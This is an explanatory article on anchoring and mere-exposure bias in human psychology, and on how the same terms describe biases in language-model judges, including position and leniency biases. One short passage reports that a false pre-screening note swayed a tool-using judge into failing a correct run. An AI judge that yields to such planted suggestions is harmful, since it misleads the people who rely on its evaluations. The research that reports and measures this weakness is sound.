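# Anchoring and familiarity: two human biases and their use to describe language models

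## Biases, norms and language models that judge

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already considered. The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after encountering them before. Experimental psychologists have studied both for decades, and in the 2020s computer scientists began using the two terms to describe the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of that work concerns models that grade text.

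In the standard human example of anchoring, reported in *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave higher scores to summaries in more predictable prose, and that this tendency was stronger than in human experts. The paper called this a familiarity bias and cited the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who made the mere-exposure effect famous.

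### Heuristics, biases and norms

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge uncertain quantities by relying on a few heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard assessment with an easier one. They compared these rules with the way people judge distance. Sharper objects look nearer, and this impression is often right because distant objects do look less sharp. But people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very good visibility. A bias, in this usage, is an error whose direction someone who knows the rule can predict.

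Anchoring can also be a useful heuristic. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, Chapman and Johnson (2000) imagine someone pricing an inherited antique chair. A dealer's price for a very similar chair in slightly better condition is a sensible starting point. If the owner starts instead from the price of a chair worth thousands more because its designer signed it, and does not adjust fully for the missing signature, the estimate will be too high.

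Calling an estimate an error requires a norm, which is either the correct answer or a rule that correct answers obey. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, subjects read short personality sketches and judged the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The norm was Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a belief on new evidence. Under this rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times likelier the sketch is for an engineer than for a lawyer. That multiplier is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times the second group's, but the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

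This design is useful because nobody needs to know how typical of an engineer any sketch is. The norm specifies how two answers should relate without specifying either answer, and researchers who test language models often use similar norms.

Norms can be disputed, however. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected that Tversky and Kahneman applied a convenient statistical rule without asking what the question meant to the people answering it. His main example is the Linda problem. Subjects read about a woman who sounds like a feminist, and most then rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". Two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone, so by that norm the answer is a fallacy. But "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and Gigerenzer reports that some 20 to 50 per cent of subjects seem to take "bank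 teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule. When researchers ask for frequencies instead of probabilities, violations fall from about 85 per cent to 20 per cent or less. The dispute is about whether subjects answered the question the experimenter meant to ask, which is at least as hard to establish when a language model responds to a prompt.

Even when researchers agree on a norm, occasional wrong answers do not establish a bias. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, require a deviation that holds on average and across a broad range of cases, and that does some harm, if only to accuracy. They suggest that most research on bias fails to meet at least one of these requirements. The requirement of a broad range is hard to meet. People typically think they are better than their peers at easy tasks but worse at difficult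 ones, so the well-known "better-than-average effect" does not extend to difficult tasks.

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of bias should include a norm. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, contrasts Thomas Kelly's norm-theoretic account, on which bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, with the functional account, which she defends. On the functional account, a bias is whatever leads a system to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, and needs some such assumption to recover depth from the flat image on the retina. Language models have many biases in the functional sense, as anything that generalises from examples must, but that does not imply error. The claim that an anchor has distorted a model's score assumes a norm for what the score should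 be, so the claim is justified only if that norm is justified.

### Procedure, result and process

Chapman and Johnson noticed that researchers use the word "anchoring" for a procedure, its result, and the psychological process that produces the result. In the procedure, the experimenter presents a salient but uninformative number, the anchor, before people make a numerical judgment. Usually the experimenter asks whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, and then asks for an estimate. The result is a final judgment too close to the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman proposed one such process, adjustment, in which a person starts from the anchor and moves away from it step by step but stops too soon. Strictly speaking, an anchoring effect is only the result, a shift in the estimate towards the anchor, whatever causes it.

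Getting the same result when a procedure is repeated on a new kind of subject doesn't show what process produced it. Chapman and Johnson give a similar warning about experiments on people, where different procedures may produce similar effects through different mechanisms. Gigerenzer makes a related complaint about vague heuristics. A psychologist can say that people judged by resemblance when they neglect background frequencies, and that they anchored on those frequencies when they rely on them too heavily. Neither label explains much, because there is one for either outcome.

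An earlier number should influence an estimate only if it is informative. In one study that Chapman and Johnson cite, participants estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe after considering a number made from their own phone numbers. A phone number has no bearing on the date, so any influence is an error. When the earlier number is informative, the norm has to specify how much influence is right.

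Mere exposure can be divided in the same way into a procedure, a result and a process. In the procedure, a researcher presents a stimulus repeatedly and records how much a person comes to like it. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, used "mere" to mean that the person only gets a chance to perceive the stimulus. Advertising does not qualify, because advertisers show the product next to something attractive. The result is increased liking. The process is still disputed. *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* lists three leading explanations: repetition may wear down a slight fear of new things, it may reduce an unpleasant uncertainty, or it may make the stimulus easier to process, which people enjoy. Zajonc (2001) denied that ease of perception could explain the effect.

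"Familiarity" can mean having met something before or having the sense of having met it. The first can occur without the second, since Zajonc reports the effect even for stimuli that people were not aware of perceiving. Stureborg and colleagues calculated how predictable each summary was and compared that figure with the score GPT-4 gave it. They measured neither kind of familiarity in the human sense, and they did not test whether GPT-4's scores rose after repeated exposure to a text.

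### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first produces a raw score, or logit, for each candidate. As Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* explains, the softmax function then exponentiates these scores and rescales them into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

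The same machinery can measure a text that already exists. Multiplying the probability of each token, given the ones before it, yields the probability of the whole sequence; Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025) identifies this as the chain rule. Such products soon become minute, so researchers work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows more negative as the token becomes less expected. Perplexity averages the log-probabilities over the text, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

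perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N))

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their logarithms are about −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which add up to −4.159 and average −1.040. The perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. A single improbable token can raise the perplexity a good deal. If the last token had a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be about 6.3.

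Low perplexity means that a text is predictable to a particular model, not that it is good or true. A false sentence in stock phrasing may well have a lower perplexity than a true one with a rare surname. Perplexity also depends on the preceding text, so a summary can be more predictable after its source article than on its own. Researchers cannot always get the probabilities they need from commercial models. Stureborg and colleagues collected scores from GPT-4 but computed perplexity with an older OpenAI model, while *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) leaves GPT-4 out of its perplexity analysis because the values were unavailable.

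Training determines the probabilities a model assigns to text. A base model is trained only to predict text in a large collection of documents. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as in an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Developers typically train it on sample requests with good responses, and often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the training makes the kinds they prefer more probable. Chatbots and most models that grade text are instruction-tuned. Because the extra training changes the probabilities, the same sentence can have different perplexities under a base model and its tuned version. Comparing the two can help researchers work out at which stage of training a bias arose.

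### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is a language model used to score or compare texts. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to evaluate, C is the context combined with it, usually a prompt with instructions, and P is the model's probability function, which generates the evaluation E token by token. A score of 8 is therefore a token whose probability depends on everything before it, including any scores the model has already produced. The prompt may ask for a number on a scale such as 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, a yes or no, the better of two texts or, more rarely, a choice from a list.

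Researchers adopted these judges because expert readers are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures are crude. BLEU and ROUGE, for example, count the overlap in wording between a translation or summary and a reference text, which works badly for stories, where two good answers may share few words. Language-model judges now grade chatbots on benchmarks, check statements against documents and give feedback to models that revise their own work. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call them the dominant way of evaluating language models. Developers also use a similar tool, the reward model, in training. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text.

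Some newer judges can use tools to gather evidence, but suggestion can still sway them. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, yet failed the run with a score of 0.70 after being given a false pre-screening note. Without the note, the score was 0.99.

For most judges, the norm is human opinion. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) defines bias as the model's rating minus the human rating, and reports values from −0.144 to +0.816 on a five-point scale, mostly on the lenient side. It is debatable whether leniency is a bias, since a judge that adds half a point to every rating still ranks the texts correctly. A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a similar example, a referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams. The referee departs systematically from the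 rules but seems incompetent rather than biased.

Agreement with people can also overstate how good a judge is, because two raters sometimes agree by chance. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, correcting for chance lowered the agreement figures by 33 to 41 percentage points. They also applied a norm that needs no human rater, namely that the order of two answers should not affect which one wins. By this test, two judges already in commercial use had a severe position bias, even though their verdicts were highly repeatable (reliability above 0.95). The 21 judges showed hardly any preference for longer answers, a bias that earlier work had often reported. That result comes from a single set of grading instructions, so it is not conclusive, but a bias in one generation of judges may be weak or absent in the next.

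Studies of people and of models report the size of such effects using a few standard measures. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Hedges' g is d corrected for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

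## The anchoring effect in people

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Each subject said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 when the number was 10, and 45 when it was 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

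In another demonstration, two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Hardly anyone can finish the calculation in that time, so Tversky and Kahneman expected the students to multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate. The product of the first three numbers is 336 in the descending order and 6 in the ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

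The first numbers in a product are relevant to the answer, unlike a number from a wheel. Chapman and Johnson see the error in the effect of order, because the product is the same whichever way the numbers are listed. If the estimates differ, the students gave the early numbers too much weight.

Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain errors people make when nobody gives them an anchor. Someone who draws a marble seven times from a bag that is 90 per cent red, putting it back each time, has a 0.48 chance of drawing red every time (0.9 to the seventh power). In a study by Bar-Hillel, most subjects preferred to bet on this rather than on drawing red once from a bag that is half red, which has a 0.50 chance. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the 90 per cent and do not lower their estimate enough.

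Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain overconfident forecasts. They proposed that when an analyst asks for a value that a stock index has only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding, people start from their best guess and stay too close to it. To test this, they had one group give such 10 per cent and 90 per cent values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds that each one exceeded the true value. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1, as expected if the second group started from the stated value or from even odds. This evidence is indirect because the researchers were guessing where people's thinking began.

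### Measuring the effect

In most later experiments, as in the wheel experiment, subjects first compare a quantity with the anchor and then estimate it. The comparison ensures that they pay attention to the anchor. Experimenters also prefer anchors that are plainly uninformative, because subjects may otherwise assume that the experimenter had a good reason to mention the number.

Experimenters must also decide how extreme to make the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, used a calibration group, people who estimate the same quantities without seeing an anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of this group's answers and the high anchor at the 85th. Researchers can then restate each anchored estimate as a percentile of the calibration group's answers, which lets them pool questions about quantities as different as river lengths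 and birth rates. If an anchor at the 85th percentile had no influence, about 15 per cent of people should answer the comparison question by saying that the true value is higher. Jacowitz and Kahneman found that answers to this question are also biased, in a way much like anchoring.

A common measure for such designs is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

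For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates ended up as far apart as the anchors. With a calibration group, researchers can also measure each anchor's effect separately. Suppose people who saw no wheel had given a median estimate of 30. The low anchor would then have lowered estimates by 5 points out of a possible 20, an index of 0.25, and the high anchor would have raised them by 15 out of a possible 35, an index of 0.43.

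The index divides the shift by the distance between the anchors, while Cohen's d divides it by the spread of people's answers. Two effects can therefore be equal on one measure and different on the other. In an experiment by Strack and Mussweiler that Chapman and Johnson describe, people estimated the year of Einstein's first visit to the United States. The absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 had as large an effect as the plausible anchors 1905 and 1939. If each pair had produced estimates ten years apart, the index would be 10 ÷ 34, or 0.29, for the plausible pair and 10 ÷ 777, or 0.01, for the absurd pair.

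### What strengthens or weakens the effect

An anchor can affect people's estimates even if they don't compare it with the quantity they are estimating, but they do have to pay attention to it. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues gave students an identification number between 1928 and 1935 on a sticky note, and later asked them to estimate how many physicians the local phone book listed. Before estimating, some students checked only whether the number was in red or blue ink. Others checked whether it had four digits, whether it exceeded 100, or whether it exceeded a nearby number (1920 or 1940). One group compared it directly with the number of physicians. In general, students gave higher estimates when the task required more attention to the number. The effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.16 for students who checked the ink, 0.29 for those who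 used the nearby number and 0.48 for those who made the direct comparison.

Of the students who had received a number, 79 per cent said that it had no effect on their answer, yet their average estimate was 322 physicians, compared with 221 among students who had not received one.

In another study, Wilson and colleagues had students copy out numbers around 4,500, supposedly for research on handwriting, and then estimate how many students at their university would develop cancer. Copying 35 numbers raised the estimates, but copying seven did not. The effect was small (r = 0.19) and only just reached statistical significance in a sample of 110, so it is weak evidence that numbers from an unrelated task can act as anchors.

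Knowledge of the subject protects people from anchoring. When students drew the number 1,930 from a bag and then estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations (159 at the time), the number raised the estimates only of those who rated their own knowledge as low.

Anchoring also depends on whether the anchor and the estimate share a scale. Chapman and Johnson report a study in which Kahneman and Knetsch asked Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 or, in another group, $200 to clean up some lakes. Residents who then estimated the average contribution gave mean estimates of $14 and $36. Others estimated what percentage of people would pay $100, and their answers, 24 and 29 per cent, did not differ reliably. The effect was modest even in dollars. The index, calculated from means instead of medians, is 22 ÷ 175, or about 0.13, roughly a third of the figure for the wheel. That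 comparison may exaggerate the difference, because $200 was far above what most people had in mind and a distant anchor lowers the index.

An anchor's effect can depend on more than its unit. Strack and Mussweiler asked for the height or the width of the Brandenburg Gate, and an anchor in metres had a much stronger effect when it described the same dimension as the question. In the United Nations study by Wilson and colleagues, the number from the bag had an effect even on students who had compared it with the number of local physicians. The effect was somewhat weaker than after a comparison with the number of countries, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

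The evidence on extreme anchors looks contradictory, partly because researchers measure the effect in different ways. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, people set selling prices for lotteries after seeing anchors up to 28 times a lottery's expected value, its average payout. The most extreme anchors still raised prices, but by a smaller proportion. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that tested many features of the procedure, found that more extreme anchors increased the effect size. Both results can be true if a more distant anchor moves people's answers further, but a smaller share of the way towards the anchor.

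Warning people about anchoring reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. Wilson and colleagues told students, before or after they saw the anchor, that a number in one's head can influence later answers, and asked them not to let this happen. Students who saw no anchor estimated 219 physicians on average. Groups told before the comparison question that large numbers push estimates up averaged between 487 and 539, while those wrongly told that large numbers push estimates down averaged 641. The students were evidently trying to correct their answers but did not know by how much. Another group read the warning only after giving their estimates, which averaged 745, and could then revise them. They lowered their estimates significantly, but the new average was still well above that of the students who had seen no anchor.

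Chapman and Johnson concluded from studies like this one that warnings do not work. The newer metastudy found that debiasing (measures designed to counter the bias) did reduce anchoring. The two findings are compatible because the earlier experiments mainly showed that a warning does not eliminate the effect.

The sources conflict on whether paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring. Chapman and Johnson counted three studies in which payment made no difference and one, by Wright and Anderson, in which it brought a marginal reduction. Wright and Anderson had also posted everyone's accuracy scores in public, which may have mattered more than the money. One of the three negative results is weak. Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever came closest to the number of physicians and found no sign that this reduced anchoring, but they had only 58 students in four groups and could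 easily have missed a moderate reduction.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, found smaller effects where experimenters offered incentives. The metastudy, an experiment, found that incentives had little or no influence. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, reported the same conflict between its survey of the literature and its own experiment. The experiment is probably the better guide here, because studies that pay participants may also differ from other studies in their questions, their anchors or the people they recruit, and a comparison across studies cannot fully separate these differences from the effect of payment. Similarly, telling people whether the answer lies above or below the anchor seemed to matter in the meta-analysis but made little or no difference in the experiment.

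### Meta-analyses and replications

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an average effect size. It draws on 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one, and reports a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), a large effect by the usual conventions. Studies with clear results are easier to publish, which tends to inflate such averages. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias in this literature, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it.

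The average is a poor guide to the result of any particular experiment. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation among results comes from real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling, is 93.73 per cent. The effects were reduced or absent for numbers that people merely happened to encounter, for anchors that described a different dimension from the question, and for random numbers.

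The finding on random numbers is awkward because the wheel of fortune is a random anchor. If random anchors have weaker effects than other anchors, part of the average effect probably comes from people who treat the anchor as a hint, which may be reasonable. The metastudy supports this, since less diagnostic anchors, which carry less information about the answer, had smaller effects. But people's opinion of the anchor does not determine how much it will influence them. Chapman and Johnson ran two experiments with randomly generated anchors. People who thought the anchor was informative showed more anchoring in one experiment and less in the other, and even people who called it uninformative moved towards it in both.

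The standard effect replicates well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), the first of the "Many Labs" projects, repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. The effects were largely the same size whether people took part in a laboratory or online, and whether they were inside or outside the United States.

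The evidence is much weaker for incidental anchors, which are numbers that happen to be present in the surroundings. In 2008 Critcher and Gilovich reported that such numbers could shift people's estimates. If so, diners should be willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records two failed attempts to replicate the finding. The second Many Labs project obtained a d of 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.30 in the original. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, Shanks and colleagues (2020) found no significant incidental anchoring in three studies, although the standard two-question procedure had robust effects. Together with the meta-analysis, these failures make it unlikely that incidental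 numbers have much influence on people.

### Anchors in court

Judges and jurors often have to turn an opinion about harm or guilt into a sum of money or a prison term, with little guidance from the law. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 29 experiments with 8,549 participants in total. People who saw an anchor made judgments closer to it than a control group that saw none, with an effect size (d) of 0.58. In experiments that compared a high anchor with a low one, d was 0.91. The second figure is expected to be larger because the two anchors pull judgments in opposite directions. Effect sizes from different anchoring studies are therefore comparable only if the studies made the same kind of comparison.

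The participants included 2,177 legal professionals, counting 244 law students. Anchoring affected them slightly less than laypeople, with a d of 0.49 against 0.64 in studies with a control group and 0.84 against 0.94 in the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so legal training offers little or no protection.

The most studied anchor is the amount the plaintiff demands. In studies with a control group, its effect had a d of 0.82, about twice the 0.43 for a mixed group of other anchors. A demand may reflect how badly the plaintiff was hurt, which would give jurors a reason to consider it. But Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which higher demands raised the award without changing how severe people thought the harm was. They also describe experiments by Englich and colleagues in which participants, including professional judges,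 chose prison sentences closer to a prosecutor's demand even when they knew the figure was random. These results are hard to explain as a sensible use of information.

Some studies suggest that an absurdly high demand backfires because the plaintiff loses credibility, while others find that awards keep rising with the demand. In the combined data, medium-sized anchors had the largest effects, though the differences were not significant. It is also unclear whether a defendant can protect himself by naming his own figure. Anchoring was weaker with such a counter-anchor in the studies that had a control group, but if anything stronger in the others.

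### Are some people more susceptible?

Anchoring reliably shifts group averages, and researchers have linked individual susceptibility to intelligence, narcissism and the "Big Five" personality traits. Finding such links requires a score for each person. One common score is the estimate minus the anchor, divided by the true value minus the anchor. If the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6, someone who answers 5.1 scores 0.9, which indicates little anchoring, while someone who answers 5.6 scores 0.4.

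If susceptibility to anchoring is a stable trait, people who stay close to the anchor on one question should tend to do so on others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, tested this with data from 41 studies and 9,825 people. They calculated four versions of a susceptibility score and found an average correlation of about 0.13 between people's scores on different questions. Only 33 of the 146 correlations exceeded 0.3, a common minimum for reliable measurement.

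Averaging over several questions makes a score more reliable. If r is the average correlation between questions and k is the number of questions, a standard formula gives the reliability of the total:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The typical study had six questions. With r = 0.126, the reliability is 0.756 ÷ 1.63, or about 0.46, below the 0.7 that researchers usually consider acceptable. Reaching 0.7 would take 17 questions.

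Low reliability makes true correlations look weaker. The expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If susceptibility and intelligence truly correlate at 0.30, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.46 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.30 × √(0.46 × 0.8), or about 0.18. A study needs roughly 240 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, but the median sample in Röseler and colleagues' data was 151. Studies like these will often miss a true correlation, and any significant correlations they report will tend to be too large. That may be why the published findings on personality contradict one another. For example, a reported link with "need for cognition", the enjoyment of effortful thinking, failed to replicate, and meta-analyses put the average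 effect of many such traits at zero.

More questions would not solve the problem, because most of the few scores that look reliable seem to measure how high people's answers generally are rather than how susceptible they are to anchors. Suppose two questions have true answers of 10 and 50, and the experimenter uses the anchors 20 and 100. Both anchors are too high, so anyone who generally gives high numbers will end up close to both and appear susceptible, even if the anchors had no influence. Röseler and colleagues found this pattern in most of the studies with high correlations between questions. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every participant both high and low anchors. The highest correlation, 0.93, was an exception, since those scores were only fairly weakly related to how high people's answers were. But it came from an experiment in which people said what they would pay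 for three hotels at once after seeing the same anchor, and three such similar questions are a poor test of a general trait.

Such a trait may not exist. If an anchor moves everyone by about the same amount, the average effect will be large and easy to replicate, while the differences between people will be mostly noise. A person's susceptibility might also vary from one moment to the next. The data are consistent with these possibilities and with a real trait that current tasks measure badly, so a failure to find a link with intelligence is nearly as uninformative as a reported link. The finding that knowledge weakens anchoring is more reliable, because it concerns what people know about the particular question and does not depend on a general susceptibility score.

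## Why anchors move human estimates

Psychologists agree that anchoring occurs but not on what causes it. Chapman and Johnson distinguish three stages at which an anchor could act: retrieving information about the quantity, combining that information into a judgment, and expressing the judgment as a number. The stage affects which remedies work. If the anchor distorts what people recall, for example, telling them to correct the final number will probably not help much.

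### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as adjustment. Epley and Gilovich later described this adjustment as a loop, as Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) recount in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. A person tests whether the anchor is a plausible answer and, if it isn't, moves up or down from it until a value seems plausible. Someone unsure of the answer finds a range of values plausible and stops at the edge nearest the anchor. If a river could be anywhere from 800 to 1,200 kilometres long, a person starting from 2,000 stops at about 1,200, and a person starting from 400 stops at about 800.

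This account explains why anchors affect people less when they know more, since their range of plausible values is narrower. It works less well for anchors that are plausible from the start. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite a study in which prices from $65,900 to $83,900 influenced valuations of a house listed at $74,900. All of these prices were plausible, so people should have given the anchor as their answer without adjusting it. But in *Anchoring revisited* (2014), participants almost never gave the anchor as their estimate.

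Röseler and colleagues turned the loop into a formula with three quantities: the size of each step (strength), the time it takes (pause) and the number of steps (number).

adjustment after time t = ⌊t ÷ pause⌋ × strength, if t < number × pause

adjustment after time t = number × strength, if t ≥ number × pause

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Suppose the anchor is 1,000 kilometres, the true length is 600, and a person lowers the estimate in six steps of 50 kilometres, one every two seconds. After five seconds the person has taken two steps and would answer 900. After twelve seconds the person has finished and answers 700, which is still 100 too high. The formula predicts that people who have less time will stay closer to the anchor.

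Earlier tests of this prediction had mixed results, and none of the researchers had preregistered their studies by recording the hypotheses and analyses in advance. Röseler and colleagues preregistered four studies with a total of 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after reading hints, for example that a river was shorter than a given figure, which was twice its true length. Half had only two minutes for 30 rivers, and the analysis used the first six. The limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by 1,629 kilometres in the hurried group and 1,507 in the other, and the difference between the groups was well within chance (d = 0.09). In another study, 368 people answered questions such as how fast a house cat can run, after seeing an answer they were told came from another participant. Those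 with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the rest. Anchoring was strong in both groups and not significantly stronger under the limit.

The remaining two studies used response formats that allow faster answers than typing, and the anchoring effect disappeared. When 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, with 4 to 22 seconds per item, they moved too far from the anchor, past the true value. Another 60 people saw a grid of letters and chose between two possible counts of the letter "b", either within one second or with no time limit. The anchors had no detectable influence on their choices.

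Pooling all four studies gives a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and anchoring (95 per cent confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). This is weaker evidence of no effect than the narrow interval suggests, because 350 of the 898 people took part in the two studies that failed to produce ordinary anchoring. The evidence against the prediction about time pressure therefore comes mainly from the other 548.

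Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the adjustment model, in which people adjust in one direction only, is wrong. They still consider adjustment the most promising kind of explanation, because researchers can state it precisely enough to refute it, and they suggest that people may adjust back and forth. If people sometimes overshoot and return, interrupting them early would not reliably leave them closer to the anchor.

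The one-directional model does not specify how long a step lasts, so it could still hold if each step takes a tiny fraction of a second. Röseler and colleagues think such short steps are unlikely, partly because people can report their steps when asked. But those reports are weak evidence of what people do spontaneously, because one of the two studies that collected them used a price negotiation and the other told participants to adjust in one direction.

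### Adjustment as a trade-off between time and error

Stopping early may be sensible if thinking uses up limited time and mental capacity. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and colleagues, 2017) models a person who starts at the anchor and considers a series of small random changes, each of which may go in either direction. The person is more likely to accept a change if, given what they know, the new value is more probable than the current one. After enough steps, the estimate no longer depends on the anchor and is correct on average. But each step takes time, so a person who uses time well will stop when the expected improvement in accuracy no longer justifies the extra time. Lieder and colleagues call this use of limited time and mental capacity resource-rational.

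Suppose the anchor is 32 units too high and each adjustment halves the remaining bias on average. Each unit of bias costs 1 point, and each adjustment costs 3 points, or 6 if time is more valuable. (This simplified example ignores the random scatter of individual estimates.)

| Adjustments | Remaining bias | Total cost at 3 points per adjustment | Total cost at 6 points per adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
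| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 31 |

If each adjustment carries a 3-point penalty, the best choice is to stop after three and accept a bias of 4, because a fourth would remove only 2 points' worth of bias. If the penalty is 6 points, it is best to stop after two, with a bias of 8. If the penalty per adjustment stays at 3 points but the penalty for errors doubles, a fourth adjustment is worthwhile and the bias falls to 2. In the model, people settle on a number of adjustments that works well on average, rather than choosing a number for each anchor. The bias therefore grows in proportion to the anchor's distance, and an anchor 64 units away would leave a bias of 8 after three adjustments.

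Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested these predictions in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, using a game about commuting. Participants saw ten past departure times for a bus and then predicted when a passenger who had just reached the stop would leave. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither. The first experiment supplied no anchor. The researchers inferred from participants' errors that they started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes, and calculated what fraction of the distance from that starting point to the true value the predictions covered.

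For the 24 people in the analysis, adjustment was 57.8 per cent when only errors were penalised, 19.6 per cent when only time was, 43.6 per cent with neither penalty and 42.5 per cent with both. The model predicts this order. The lowest figure may have another explanation, because players who lost points only for time did best by clicking anywhere at once. But that does not explain why a time penalty also reduced adjustment from 57.8 to 42.5 per cent when errors were penalised. In a second experiment, which did supply anchors, adjustment again fell with the penalty for time and rose with the penalty for error.

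Röseler and colleagues object that this task differs so much from the usual ones that it is hard to say whether the effect is anchoring. In at least the first experiment, participants made no comparison with a supplied number, and they learned the correct answer after every prediction. The objection is fair, but two of Röseler and colleagues' own studies also departed from the usual format, and those are the two that found no normal anchoring effect.

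One group also charged people for each second, which gives them a reason to stop thinking early, while the other set a deadline, which may only make them think faster. Lieder and colleagues have good evidence that people trade accuracy for speed in this game, but not that the same trade-off explains why a wheel of fortune affects estimates about the United Nations.

### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that the comparison question changes which facts people think of. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person checks whether it could be 3,000 miles long by looking for facts that fit, such as the distance between the northern and southern borders of the United States. With an anchor of 200 miles, the person may think only of the length of Louisiana. These facts then come to mind easily when the person estimates the river's length,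 and they pull the estimate towards the anchor. The theory is called selective accessibility because the comparison makes some facts more accessible than others.

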